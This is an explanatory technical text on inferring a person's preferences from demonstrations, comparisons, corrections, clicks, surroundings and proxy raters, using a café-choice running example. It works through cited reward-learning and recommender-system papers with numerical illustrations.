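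Supervised reward inference is probably impractical for a single café-goer, since it would take dozens of tasks in which someone already knew what the person wanted. An observer could pool such tasks across people with different preferences, provided they all made the same kinds of mistakes. Feasible-set methods instead require demonstrators who share preferences, though their mistakes may differ. With only one person to watch, the practical choice is usually to write a model by hand with one or two biases and fit it several times, using different assumed values for whatever the observer doesn't know. If the direction of the preference changes between fits, the observer should next watch choices that those fits predict differently.

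## Choosing cheaper signals of preference

A café-goer makes one choice an evening, and an observer needs more of those choices for each bias added to the behavioural model. People also reveal what they want in quicker ways, such as answering a question, tapping on a menu or pushing a robot out of the way. A planner who wants to use these signals has to know how much each one reveals, how long it takes to give and how it tends to mislead.

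### One formula for every signal

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice. The person picks an option c from a set of options C, and each option stands for an outcome, written ψ(c). The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of the signal:

P(c | R, C) = exp(beta × R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(beta × R(ψ(c′)))

R(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the outcome, averaged if several outcomes are possible, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. To use a new kind of signal, an observer has to specify what the person could have done instead and what each alternative would have led to.

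Suppose a delivery robot can bring the person coffee from the near café by one of three routes. The river route is worth 2 units to the person, the street route is worth 1, and the route across a neighbour's flower bed is worth 0. Beta is 1.

- **Demonstration.** The person steers the robot along a route. The options are all the routes they could have steered, and each one stands for itself. They show it the river with a probability of e² / (e² + e + 1), or 67%.
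- **Comparison.** The person watches recordings of the river trip and the street trip and picks one. There are only two options, and they pick the river 73% of the time.
- **Correction.** The robot heads for the flower bed and the person pushes it. The options are all the pushes they could have given, including none. Each stands for the route the robot would take if it bent the rest of its path smoothly to fit the push. If the pushes lead to the same three routes, the person pushes towards the river 67% of the time.
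- **Switching off.** The person can press the off button or leave it alone. Pressing it stands for the trip so far followed by standing still. If a robot stranded among the flowers is worth −1, the person presses the button only 27% of the time, even though they dislike the route.

The preferences a signal can reveal depend on how the outcomes the person chooses between differ. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach a goal without dirtying a rug. A comparison between two trips that both reach the goal shows whether the person minds the robot crossing the rug, but not whether they want it to reach the goal. A demonstration also shows that they want it to reach the goal, because they could have led it somewhere else.

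The choice of signal is also evidence of what a person wants. Someone who switches the robot off could have corrected it instead, so they probably thought a small correction wouldn't be enough. Jeon and colleagues don't expect the formula to fit every kind of feedback. It also has the same problems as the Boltzmann rule, including an unknown beta that may differ from one signal to the next.

### When the observer misjudges the options

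An observer who asks for a comparison chooses the options and so knows what they are, but one who watches a demonstration has to assume what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

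Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on four grids where a robot has to reach a goal and may cross lava. They gave the robot and the simulated person different sets of possible routes and measured how much reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong set. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, but the averages differed:

| Routes the robot assumed | Was the best route open to the person? | Average loss |
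|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

The last average comes from 24 trials with a standard deviation of 6.4, so a few extreme cases, the worst with a loss of 24.7, account for most of it. These cases arise when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumed. For example, suppose a person has two routes, both long and crossing a lot of lava, and takes the slightly better one. The robot assumes the alternatives were all shorter and crossed less lava, so it infers that the person prefers long routes and lava.

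Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, but Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. They imagine someone with limited control of a joystick teaching a robot arm to carry coffee, who can't avoid spilling most of it. A robot that compares this attempt with every possible movement may infer that the person wants to spill coffee. One that compares it only with clumsier attempts infers that they want to keep the cup upright. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that assumes too many options learns the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few learns nothing.

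The two papers also disagree about which mistake makes the robot overconfident. Freedman and colleagues found that assuming the person had too few options tended to do so, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming too many does. Their proof treats the person as perfectly rational, so each extra option can only rule out more reward functions. If choices are noisy, an extra option can also cancel evidence. For example, if someone picks a café that charges 3 for a coffee over one that charges 2, the choice is evidence that they prefer more expensive cafés to cheaper ones. But if they could also have picked a café charging 4, the same choice favours neither preference.

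Which advice to follow seems to depend on whether the person could have done the best thing. A long list of options does little harm when someone is choosing between cafés, because they can usually pick the best one, but a beginner with a joystick usually can't make the best movement. Waiting for people to show everything they can do takes too long, because they avoid their worst options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly reliable teacher (beta = 5) who can either tilt a cup or turn it over has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations.

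### Information and effort

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits.

Suppose a person takes 10 seconds to compare two cafés and 40 seconds to pick the best of eight, since they have to read all eight descriptions. The comparison gives at most 1 bit, or 6 bits a minute, and the choice among eight gives at most 3 bits, or 4.5 bits a minute. If the person already knew the eight cafés and could choose in 15 seconds, that choice would give up to 12 bits a minute. A walk that the observer can tell apart from 1,023 other possible walks gives up to 10 bits. If the person spends an hour walking just to give a demonstration, that is at most 0.17 bits a minute, but if they were going anyway and a phone records the route, the demonstration takes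 almost no extra time.

Noise lowers all these figures because part of the variation in people's answers has nothing to do with their preferences. The information in an answer is its unpredictability minus the unpredictability that would remain if the observer knew the preference. When the observer starts with even odds on the direction of a 1-unit preference, a comparison gives the right answer 73% of the time and carries only 0.16 bits. (The earlier figure of 0.46 nats an evening measured how fast the odds grow instead.) Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, note that Christiano and colleagues (2017) assumed simulated people answer wrongly 10% of the time. At that rate a comparison carries at most 0.53 bits.

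Noise can also change which question is better to ask. Suppose a person has one favourite among eight cafés and likes the other seven equally, and the observer doesn't know which one is the favourite. In 40 seconds, the person can either pick the best of the eight or compare them in four pairs.

| Favourite's lead over the others | One choice among eight | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.12 bits | 0.16 bits |
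| 3 units | 1.45 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Any lead, no noise | 3 bits | 1 bit |

The single choice is better when the favourite stands out and slightly worse when it doesn't.

An observer can also calculate in advance how much information each kind of signal is likely to add, and weigh that against its cost. Jeon and colleagues calculated the likely information in their test environments, without weighing it against cost. They found that demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and that comparisons became better later for fine-tuning.

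### Comparisons and ratings

Comparisons are especially useful for rare situations. Watching 127 evenings with the friend who comes once a month would take at least ten years, but asking 127 questions about such evenings takes 21 minutes at 10 seconds each. An answer is as informative as an observed choice only if imagined choices follow the same preference with the same beta as real ones. The questions also have to vary, because someone who hears the same question 127 times will remember their first answer and repeat it.

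People's stated preferences can differ from their choices. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that people may not report their preferences honestly and that a question's wording can influence their answers. A comparison between two options also doesn't show whether the person wants either one. Someone who would rather stay in can still say which café is better, so the observer should sometimes include staying in as an option.

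A rating out of ten can carry up to 3.3 bits, but the observer has to know what the person means by a seven. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did compared with what they expected. If people rate cafés the same way, three stars for a famous café and three stars for a kiosk mean different things. In the formula, a punishment therefore stands for the behaviour the person expected, which the observer may never have seen.

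Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound on how many comparisons are enough. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people's answers follow the Boltzmann formula with a beta of 1. To find behaviour whose expected reward is within ε of the best, their method needs a number of comparisons of order

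κ²d² / ε²

The formula for how many human answers Zhan and colleagues' method needs doesn't include the number of states or actions, whereas an earlier method needed a number that grew with the square of the number of states. Zhan and colleagues avoid this growth by first learning how the environment works without asking anyone. They then choose pairs of trajectories that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not cover. They collect the answers only after choosing all the pairs, so many people can answer at once.

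κ measures how little people's answers reveal when one option is far better than the other. It equals 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most one-sided comparison possible, where p is the probability of the more likely answer. If total rewards range from 0 to 1, κ is 5.1. If they range from 0 to 5, κ is 150 and the bound is about 870 times as high. With three features, ε = 0.1 and the smaller range, the formula gives about 23,000 comparisons, before constants and a factor for the number of steps. The Fisher information calculation used earlier would suggest about 1,500 for estimating three weights to within 0.1, so this bound too is better for predicting growth than for setting a budget.

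Zhan and colleagues reduce κ by asking people to compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. One action usually changes the total reward much less, so choosing between left and right at a corner is less one-sided than choosing between two whole evenings. But single actions are harder to compare well, because the formula assumes that the person takes into account everything that follows from each one.

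Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They used ten simulated environments, of which six involved walking, running or swimming robots, one involved a robot arm, and three involved driving on roads. A program generated 10,000 items of each kind of feedback from the true reward. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind, then trained a robot or car to maximise the model's reward.

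Comparisons, the most widely used kind of feedback, had no general advantage. Scores and comparisons for groups of situations usually gave the best results, though demonstrations did best for the swimming robot. When the researchers added noise, ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than group scores did. But this correlation predicted performance poorly. In one environment with a human-shaped robot, reward models that correlated weakly with the true reward still produced nearly expert behaviour. Averaging the models for all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind for a running robot but did no better than average for a walking robot.

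These results show that the other kinds of feedback can work, but not which kind takes people the least effort. At 10 seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take about 28 hours, and 10,000 demonstrations would take far longer. The group scores may also have performed better than they would in practice, because the program computed them by averaging true rewards, which no person could do. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such scores from people is difficult.

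### Surroundings and rough instructions

People also leave evidence of their preferences in their surroundings. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a busy room, someone has probably taken care not to knock it over. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to infer a reward function from a single observed state. Its method calculates how likely each past that could have led to that state would be under each candidate reward function.

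The tests used small simulated rooms. A robot instructed only to reach a door learned from the state of the room to avoid a vase and a toy train on the way. With no instructions at all, the robot inferred from two apples in a previously empty basket that it should pick more apples. In another room, a battery was missing and the toy train was running, so the robot learned to supply the train with batteries. It couldn't tell whether the person wanted the train to run or to get rid of batteries, but in that room both led to the right behaviour.

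The method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. The person would have left it intact whether or not they cared about it, so the robot inferred nothing and broke it. Two simpler methods that penalise changes to the room kept this vase intact, but neither picked the apples. A robot can therefore learn preferences from its surroundings only about things the person had some reason to change.

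The observer also has to know how the surroundings came about. Shah and colleagues gave the robot a complete model of how the room works and a list of relevant features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and reproduced a skill in a simulated robot from one observed state. Inferring preferences from a real home is harder. For example, a loyalty card with eight stamps from the near café shows eight visits there, but not how many evenings the person spent at the far café, which may not have a loyalty card.

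Another signal that takes little effort to collect is a rough reward function that a designer writes by hand, such as "1 point for the near café, 0 for the far one". Inverse reward design, as Jeon and colleagues describe it, treats this function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. It models the designer as choosing from all the reward functions they might have written, where each one stands for the behaviour it produces in the designer's test environments.

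This limits how much we can learn from the rough function. Suppose the designer gives each of three features a weight from 1 to 10, which allows 1,000 possible settings, or about 10 bits. If the designer tested only evenings when both cafés were open, and the program could only go to one or the other, those settings produce just two behaviours. The designer's choice then gives at most 1 bit of information about what they want, and doesn't show what the program should do when the near café closes. Testing in more varied environments adds information, and later methods can use the remaining uncertainty to act more cautiously.

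### Other people's preferences

An observer who has just met the café-goer may already know a lot about the neighbours, whose preferences can serve as a Bayesian prior. Recommender systems are the programs that choose what to show each user of a social network, shop or streaming service. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) explains that most of them work by finding patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that".

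This prior is more useful the more alike the neighbours are. If the near café's advantage has a standard deviation of 1 unit among the neighbours, knowing the distribution is as informative as watching the new person for about five evenings. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is as informative as about 20 evenings, and with 0.2, as 127.

The prior requires no data from the new person, but it biases estimates for unusual people toward the average. Suppose the neighbours prefer the near café by 1 unit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the new person prefers the far one by 1 unit. After 20 evenings, the combined estimate will typically still be close to zero. The error shrinks with more evenings, as long as the observer hasn't underestimated how much people differ. Measuring how much they differ requires panel data, with several evenings from each neighbour.

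### Clicks and viewing time

Clicks and viewing times accumulate without extra effort from the user. In the formula, the options for a click are the items on the screen, plus clicking on nothing. Each item stands for what the user expected from its title or picture before opening it. A viewing time is a series of choices between carrying on and stopping. A long viewing time does not always show interest, since someone who spends five minutes on a café's menu may be looking forward to dinner or unable to find the prices.

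Stray and colleagues say that current recommender systems struggle with long-term outcomes, and they list non-behavioural feedback as an important open problem. They also ask what a platform should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder and that person wants to watch dieting videos. The person's clicks show that they want to watch the videos, but not whether they would endorse that wish on reflection.

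Collecting more clicks doesn't reduce a constant bias. Suppose an app always lists the near café first, and this makes people click on it as though it were half a unit better. The estimate will be off by 0.5 however many clicks the app records. Watching the person on about 20 evenings gives a typical error of the same size, and each further evening reduces it. If the app sometimes lists the far café first and records the order, the observer can estimate the effect of the order and subtract it. Most distortions are harder to vary on purpose.

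### Labels and stand-ins from AI models

An AI model can answer comparison questions in place of a person. Metz and colleagues expect this could greatly improve efficiency when human answers are hard to collect at scale, but they leave it to future work.

The model's answers can't contain more information about the café-goer than the model has. If it has only the street they live on, its labels amount to a prior based on other people, with the same weakness for anyone unusual. Asking the model again doesn't help much, because it will usually repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model's answers match a person's true preferences on 80% of questions. If the person picks the option they prefer 73% of the time and answers independently each time, the majority of three answers is right 82% of the time. Three answers from the person are slightly better than any number of labels from that model, and a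 fourth and fifth would add more.

A more personal version starts with a long interview. A language model receives the transcript and answers new questions as that person would. The interview is direct data about whatever the person discussed, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about people in general. If the interview didn't cover evenings with friends, the model's answers about such evenings may reflect what most people want.

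A simulated person is usually judged by how often its answers match the real person's, but this agreement rate is easy to misread. With a 1-unit preference and a beta of 1, the real person gives the same answer twice only 61% of the time. A simulation that always picks the option they truly prefer agrees with them 73% of the time, and no simulation could do better on that question. The agreement rate is therefore more useful when compared with how consistently the person answers the same question twice. A second useful comparison is with the agreement rate of a model that has no transcript. If most residents prefer the near café, a model that always answers "near" will also agree with this person 73% of the time, so the test has to include questions on which the person differs from their neighbours.

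The following table compares the signals, with times and bits from the examples above where they apply.

| Signal | Cost to the person | Information | Usual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The length of the task, or almost nothing if they were doing it anyway | Up to log₂ of the number of things they could have done | The observer assumes options that the person lacked or didn't notice |
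| Comparison | About 10 seconds | At most 1 bit, or 0.16 for a 1-unit preference | Wording, and imagined choices that differ from real ones |
| Rating out of ten | A few seconds | At most 3.3 bits | Expectations and different uses of the scale |
| Correction | One push | Up to log₂ of the number of distinguishable pushes | Clumsy pushes, and no evidence about anything that every push leaves unchanged |
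| Switching off | One press | At most 1 bit | Shows that something is wrong but not what |
| State of the surroundings | None | Depends on how differently people with other preferences would have left things | No evidence about things they had no occasion to change |
| Designer's rough reward function | Minutes to hours of the designer's time | At most log₂ of the number of behaviours it could produce in the tests | Unreliable in situations the designer didn't test |
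| Other people's choices | None | Worth 5 evenings if preferences vary by 1 unit, 127 if by 0.2 | Pulls unusual people towards the average |
| Clicks and viewing time | None | At most log₂ of the number of options on the screen for each click | Position, appearance and short-term appeal |
| Labels from an AI model | None | No more than the model has about the person | The same mistakes every time |
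| Simulated individual | A long interview | The interview, plus what the model knows about similar people | Typical answers wherever the interview has gaps |

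## Checking whether a proxy can stand in for direct data

To correct a bias in clicks, such as the one from always listing the near café first, an observer has to know something about how clicks relate to preferences. Two groups of researchers have each identified conditions that are sufficient for making such corrections. One group uses a single trusted signal to interpret all the others. The other uses proxy data to learn which situations call for different answers, then a little direct data to learn the answers. Neither set of conditions is necessary, so a proxy that meets neither may still help, but there is no guarantee.

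### One trusted button

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) examines how a platform can tell whether its users value a post. People reply to posts that make them angry and click on posts to find out what they are about, so neither action shows that they value the post. Milli and colleagues treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, and try to infer the probability that V = 1 (the user values the post) from everything the user did.

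The method needs one action, called the anchor (A), whose meaning the platform already knows. Strong, explicit feedback, such as reporting a post, could serve as the anchor. The platform has to specify P(V = 1 | A = 1), the probability that a user values a post given that they took the anchor action on it. This probability should be close to 0 for negative feedback and close to 1 for positive feedback.

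The platform also has to draw a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The variables with arrows into A are its parents, and the variables A has arrows to are its children. Milli and colleagues make three assumptions about the anchor:

1. **It is sensitive to value.** Whatever else users did, they are more likely (or less likely) to take the anchor action on a post they value than on one they don't.
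2. **It has no children.** The anchor action doesn't affect any other action. This is plausible for a button that removes the post, since pressing it is usually the last thing a user does there.
3. **One-sided conditional independence.** Once the user has taken the anchor action, its other parents reveal nothing more about value. The reasoning is that people give strong feedback only when they are sure.

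If P(V = 1 | A = 1) is exactly 0, the third assumption holds automatically, because the user doesn't value any post that gets the anchor action.

The identification argument goes as follows. Let b be some combination of the other actions, such as "clicked but did not reply". For a = 0 and a = 1,

P(A = a, b) = P(b, V = 0) × P(A = a | b, V = 0) + P(b, V = 1) × P(A = a | b, V = 1)

The platform's logs supply the left-hand side. If the platform also knows how likely the anchor action is in each case, the only unknowns are P(b, V = 0) and P(b, V = 1). The first assumption ensures that neither equation repeats the other, so together they determine both unknowns. Dividing P(b, V = 1) by the sum of the unknowns gives the probability that a user who did b values the post.

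But the platform doesn't log value, so it can't look up how likely the anchor action is on valued and unvalued posts. Under the second assumption, this probability depends only on the anchor's parents. With the third, the platform can calculate it from the logs, P(V = 1 | A = 1), the overall share of valued posts, and how often the anchor's other parents occur on valued and unvalued posts, which is the hardest of these to obtain.

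### The same log, three answers

Suppose users value half of all posts. They press "See less often" on 10% of posts and never on one they value, so they press it on 20% of the posts they don't value. They reply to 30% of posts, and they both reply and press the button on 1% of all posts. How likely is it that a user values a post they replied to?

If replying and pressing the button are independent given whether a post is valued, then the 1% of posts with both actions are 20% of the unvalued posts with a reply. Unvalued posts with a reply therefore make up 5% of all posts. Another 25% of all posts have a reply and are valued, so the share of posts with a reply that are valued is 25/30, or 0.83.

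Now suppose that users press the button on 40% of the unvalued posts they reply to, double the average of 20%, perhaps because users who have read a post closely are surer that they dislike it. The same 1% then implies that only 2.5% of all posts are both unvalued and replied to, so the answer is 27.5/30, or 0.92. But users who enjoy an argument might press the button less often. If they press it on only 10% of the unvalued posts they reply to, the answer is 0.67.

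The log is identical in all three cases, so a longer log wouldn't help to choose between them. A log can occasionally show that an assumption is wrong, though. Suppose users click on 30% of posts, and both click and press the button on 8%. If the two actions were independent given whether the user values the post, 40% of all posts would be both unvalued and clicked, which is impossible because only 30% are clicked. The estimated probability that a user values a clicked post would be −0.33.

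The answer also depends on the other inputs. If one press in ten is on a post the user values, the answer under independence rises from 0.83 to 0.92. If users value only 20% of posts instead of half, it falls to 0.73. Milli and colleagues say that the overall share of valued posts doesn't matter much because it only rescales the result. That is true for ranking posts in this example, since changing the share multiplies every post's probability of being unvalued by the same factor. The share matters more if the platform wants to show only posts that the user probably values.

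### Clicks and replies on Twitter

Milli and colleagues applied the method to three days of data on Twitter's algorithmic notifications, which recommended tweets to millions of users. They used the "See less often" button as the anchor. They considered favouriting as an anchor, but people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or end a conversation.

Milli and colleagues compared three networks. The first assumed that a user's actions are independent of one another given whether the user values the tweet. The second added arrows wherever one action is technically required for another, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. The third, the full model, also had arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often". The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a tweet after each action, against a starting probability of 0.5. The zeros in the table are negative estimates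 that Milli and colleagues set to zero.

| Action | All independent given value | Only required steps | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification in the app | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Users can press "See less often" without clicking on the notification, but they are more likely to press it after clicking, probably because they want to see the tweet first. In a model without an arrow from clicking to pressing "See less often", clicking wrongly counts as evidence that people don't value the tweet.

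The full model can also account for combinations of actions. Spending a long time in the app is strong evidence of value if the user opened it from a notification on their phone's home screen (0.91), but not if they were already in the app and clicked there (0.64). A score that adds up points for each action could not make that distinction.

To fit the full model, Milli and colleagues needed to know how often people click on notifications they value and on ones they don't. They estimated this by comparing clicks on notifications that Twitter had sent at random with clicks on ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. For example, if people clicked on 10% of the random notifications and 30% of the chosen ones, they would have clicked on 10% of the notifications they didn't value and 50% of the ones they did.

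Their equations imply that the anchor cancels out of the full model's estimate for clicks, so the 0.65 comes entirely from comparing random with chosen notifications. If the data used to fit the model resemble the chosen notifications, 0.65 corresponds to people clicking on random ones about 70% as often as on chosen ones. If users had valued 20% of the random notifications, the same click rates would give 0.75. Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic for rough estimates, and warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value.

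They therefore set four numbers by hand:

- the overall share of valued notifications (0.5)
- the probability that a user values a tweet after pressing the button (0)
- the share of random notifications that users valued (0)
- the share of chosen notifications that users valued (0.5)

The first assumption is also doubtful in some cases. The button appears only in the app's notifications tab, so someone who sees a notification only on their home screen can't press it, whether or not they value the tweet.

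The study did not check its estimates of value against outside data, such as a survey asking users which tweets they valued. Milli and colleagues tested only whether the estimates fitted their expectations, for example that every action except opting out of notifications should raise the probability of value above 0.5. The full model's estimates did, which is somewhat reassuring, but they had already used the same expectations to notice that the second model was wrong and add the missing arrows. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that leaving out a dependence can reverse a conclusion than it does for the estimate of 0.65.

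### Learning from a student doctor

The anchor method needs one signal with a known meaning. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the observer has a small sample of direct comparisons and a large sample of proxy comparisons. In its example, an experienced doctor supplies a few prescriptions and student doctors supply many. Two patients, both students in their twenties, have morning headaches. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the experienced doctor knows that headaches after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test. Both doctors give a third patient, a 40-year-old teacher with fever, nausea and back pain, different advice from what they gave the first two.

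Each doctor's policy gives every possible answer a probability for each patient. Zhu and colleagues state four conditions under which the student's policy helps a program learn the expert's:

1. **Shared level sets.** The expert treats two patients identically if and only if the student does. The two doctors may disagree about what to prescribe, but they sort patients into the same groups.
2. **Image inclusion.** Every way in which the expert answers some patient is also how the student answers some patient, though perhaps the wrong one. A student who never orders blood tests would fail this condition.
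3. **Low-dimensional encoding.** A short list of D numbers is enough to describe any answer policy that either doctor uses for a patient. Small changes in the numbers make small changes in the answers, and vice versa.
4. **Lipschitz continuity.** If the student answers two patients in nearly the same way, so does the expert. More exactly, the difference between the expert's answers is at most a fixed multiple, L, of the difference between the student's.

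The third condition is needed because language allows so many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments and answers only ten fragments long, describing an arbitrary policy for a single patient would take about 10⁴⁷ numbers. Sensible medical advice makes up a tiny part of the possible answers. For someone choosing between two cafés, D is 1, because the probability of going to the near one fully describes the policy.

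Together, the first and fourth conditions mean that someone who knows how the student would answer could work out how the expert would answer, without seeing the patient. This requirement differs from accuracy. A rater who always prefers the opposite of what the expert prefers can satisfy all four conditions, because a program can learn to reverse the answers from only a few direct comparisons. But even a rater who agrees with the expert about 95% of patients can fail, if the rater can't distinguish the other 5% from patients who need different treatment.

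The headache example comes close to failing for this reason. Zhu and colleagues say that the expert recognises that morning headaches need more investigation than other headaches. A student who prescribes painkillers for all headaches groups together patients whom the expert separates, so no rule for translating the student's answers can be right for both morning and afternoon headaches. The student has to notice that morning headaches are different, but doesn't need to know what to do about them.

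Zhu and colleagues accept that the conditions may seem strong but think they can guide the choice of raters. They expect student doctors, but not crowd workers with no medical background, to recognise the relevant details of a patient's problem, because that is part of basic medical training.

In slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, Zhu and colleagues replace the first and fourth conditions with a single requirement that the difference between the expert's answers to any two patients be at most L times the difference between the student's. This implies that the expert treats patients alike whenever the student does, but no longer requires the reverse. The student may therefore make needless distinctions but still must not miss any that matter.

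### Proxy data first, direct data second

The conditions lead to a method with two stages. In the first, a program learns the student's policy from the large proxy sample. The program has an encoder, which turns a patient's description into a few numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into probabilities for the possible answers. (A linear map between them puts the numbers into the form that the decoder needs.)

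In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze all these parts and use the direct data to train an adapter inserted between the encoder and the linear map. The adapter changes one short list of numbers into another, so that a list meaning "this is a patient for painkillers" can become one meaning "this is a patient for a blood test".

In the café example, suppose an observer knows from the neighbours' choices how much they prefer the near café in each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no facts. The adapter models the new person's preference as a + b times the neighbours' preference, so the observer has to estimate only two numbers, a and b, instead of 1,024. Reaching the earlier target of a typical standard error of 0.2 then takes about 250 evenings instead of 130,000. But if rain makes no difference to the neighbours and a large difference to this person, the adapter will still treat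 wet and dry evenings alike, and observing more evenings won't correct the error.

Some direct data are always necessary, because even unlimited proxy data identify only the proxy policy. The neighbours' choices are the same whether the new person shares their tastes (b = 1) or has the opposite ones (b = −1). The four conditions imply that a suitable adapter exists, but they don't identify which one it is.

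### What the bounds prove

Zhu and colleagues compare two sample sizes. With the encoder and decoder already known, a sufficient number of direct comparisons is of order

(D/ε²) × (C√D/ε)^D × log(C√D/ε)

where C combines several constants, including how sharply the adapter and decoder can change their output. The formula also has a small term for the required confidence. Without proxy data, the corresponding number has nearly the same form, but with D replaced by D′, the number of dimensions in a general-purpose description of the question. They assume that D′ is much larger than D.

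D appears in the exponent, so reducing it can save an enormous amount of data. With the constants set as low as the formulas conveniently allow (C = 96 with proxy data) and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 660,000 direct comparisons for D = 1 and 2.7 billion for D = 2. Without proxy data, the figure is about 5 × 10³⁵ for D′ = 10. These numbers are useless for planning how much data to collect, but they show that even a few unnecessary dimensions would greatly increase the amount needed.

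The abstract's claim that proxy data "can provably improve the sample complexity" is stronger than the comparison of these two numbers supports. Both numbers are upper bounds on the data needed. To prove that direct data alone requires more, Zhu and colleagues would need a lower bound for learning without a proxy, and the theorems don't provide one. A better method of learning from direct data might need far fewer than 10³⁵ comparisons. The 1,024-combination café example has the same weakness, because an observer who could safely assume that the effects of the ten facts add together would need 1,400 evenings instead of 130,000.

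The first bound also counts only direct data and assumes that stage one learned the encoder and decoder without error. Zhu and colleagues consider this reasonable when the proxy sample is much larger than the direct one. But a large sample doesn't guarantee that training finds the right encoder, and if the encoder misses a distinction, the adapter can't correct the resulting error.

A small ε means only that the learned policy would fit new comparisons about as well as it fits the sample. The policy can still be wrong if the adapter can't represent the expert's policy.

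The first version of the paper, from December 2024, reports no experiments and describes an empirical evaluation as under way. The 2025 slides describe a numerical example with inputs of five numbers and three possible answers. The proxy is made by dividing the true policy's log-probabilities by 5, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the true policy gives one answer 90% of the time and the others 5% each, the proxy gives the first answer 47% of the time. In terms of Boltzmann rationality, the student has the same preferences as the expert but a beta one-fifth as large. This is about the mildest fault a proxy can have, since the student's favourite answer is always the expert's. The example illustrates the conditions but can't show whether real students and experts meet them.

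### Five kinds of validity evidence

Psychologists have long had to judge whether a test measures something they can't observe, such as intelligence or depression. Milli and colleagues borrow five kinds of evidence from the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook for the field. The table applies them to a café app that records clicks and bookings and has a "Don't suggest this again" button.

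| Evidence | Question | Check for the café app |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the recorded signals cover what matters? | List what makes an evening good for the person, and note what the app never records, such as the company |
| Cognitive processes | Do people act for the reasons assumed? | Ask users to think aloud as they press the button, since some may press it only because they have already booked |
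| Internal structure | Do the signals relate to one another as expected? | See whether a booking is stronger evidence than a click, and whether any estimated probability is negative |
| Relations with other variables | Does the estimate agree with outside evidence, and ignore what it should ignore? | Compare it with recorded evenings and survey answers, and test whether it changes with the order of the list |
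| Consequences | Do things get better when a program acts on the estimate? | Watch for more complaints or more people deleting the app |

The first kind of evidence may rule out a proxy before the later checks. If clicks are the only signal, Milli and colleagues would doubt any measure of value derived from them, and they recommend giving users richer ways to respond. Evidence from consequences comes last, but a planner can't skip it because a proxy that passes every earlier check can fail once a program optimises for it.

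### Testing the assumptions

The most useful way to test an anchor is to ask users directly about a random sample of posts. In the earlier example, the share of replied-to posts that users value was either 0.83 or 0.92, depending on the assumption. Answers about 100 such posts give a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, which is usually small enough to tell the two values apart. The planner should also ask users about posts on which they pressed the button, to check that they don't value those posts.

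Some tests need only the log. The planner can check the times of actions to see whether users do anything to a post after pressing the button. If they do, that casts doubt on the assumption that the anchor has no children. The planner can also check whether anyone presses the button after each combination of other actions. If nobody does after a given combination, the button can't separate valued from unvalued posts with that combination. The planner can also refit the model with different hand-set inputs. If a conclusion changes when the share of valued random notifications goes from 0 to 0.2, it needs better evidence for that share.

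For a proxy of the student-doctor kind, the planner should look for situations that the proxy treats alike and collect direct data on whether the person does too. Suppose clicks show the same preference for the near café on evenings alone and evenings with a friend, but the person goes there 73% of the time when alone and 27% of the time with the friend. Twenty direct observations of each kind of evening would typically show a difference of more than three standard errors. If the rates are instead 73% and 62%, the planner needs about 146 observations of each kind for the difference to reach two standard errors. A small test detects only large failures, so the planner should use it on the distinctions most likely to matter.

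The planner can test image inclusion differently, by looking in the direct data for choices that the proxy never makes, such as a strong preference for the far café when the neighbours never strongly prefer it.

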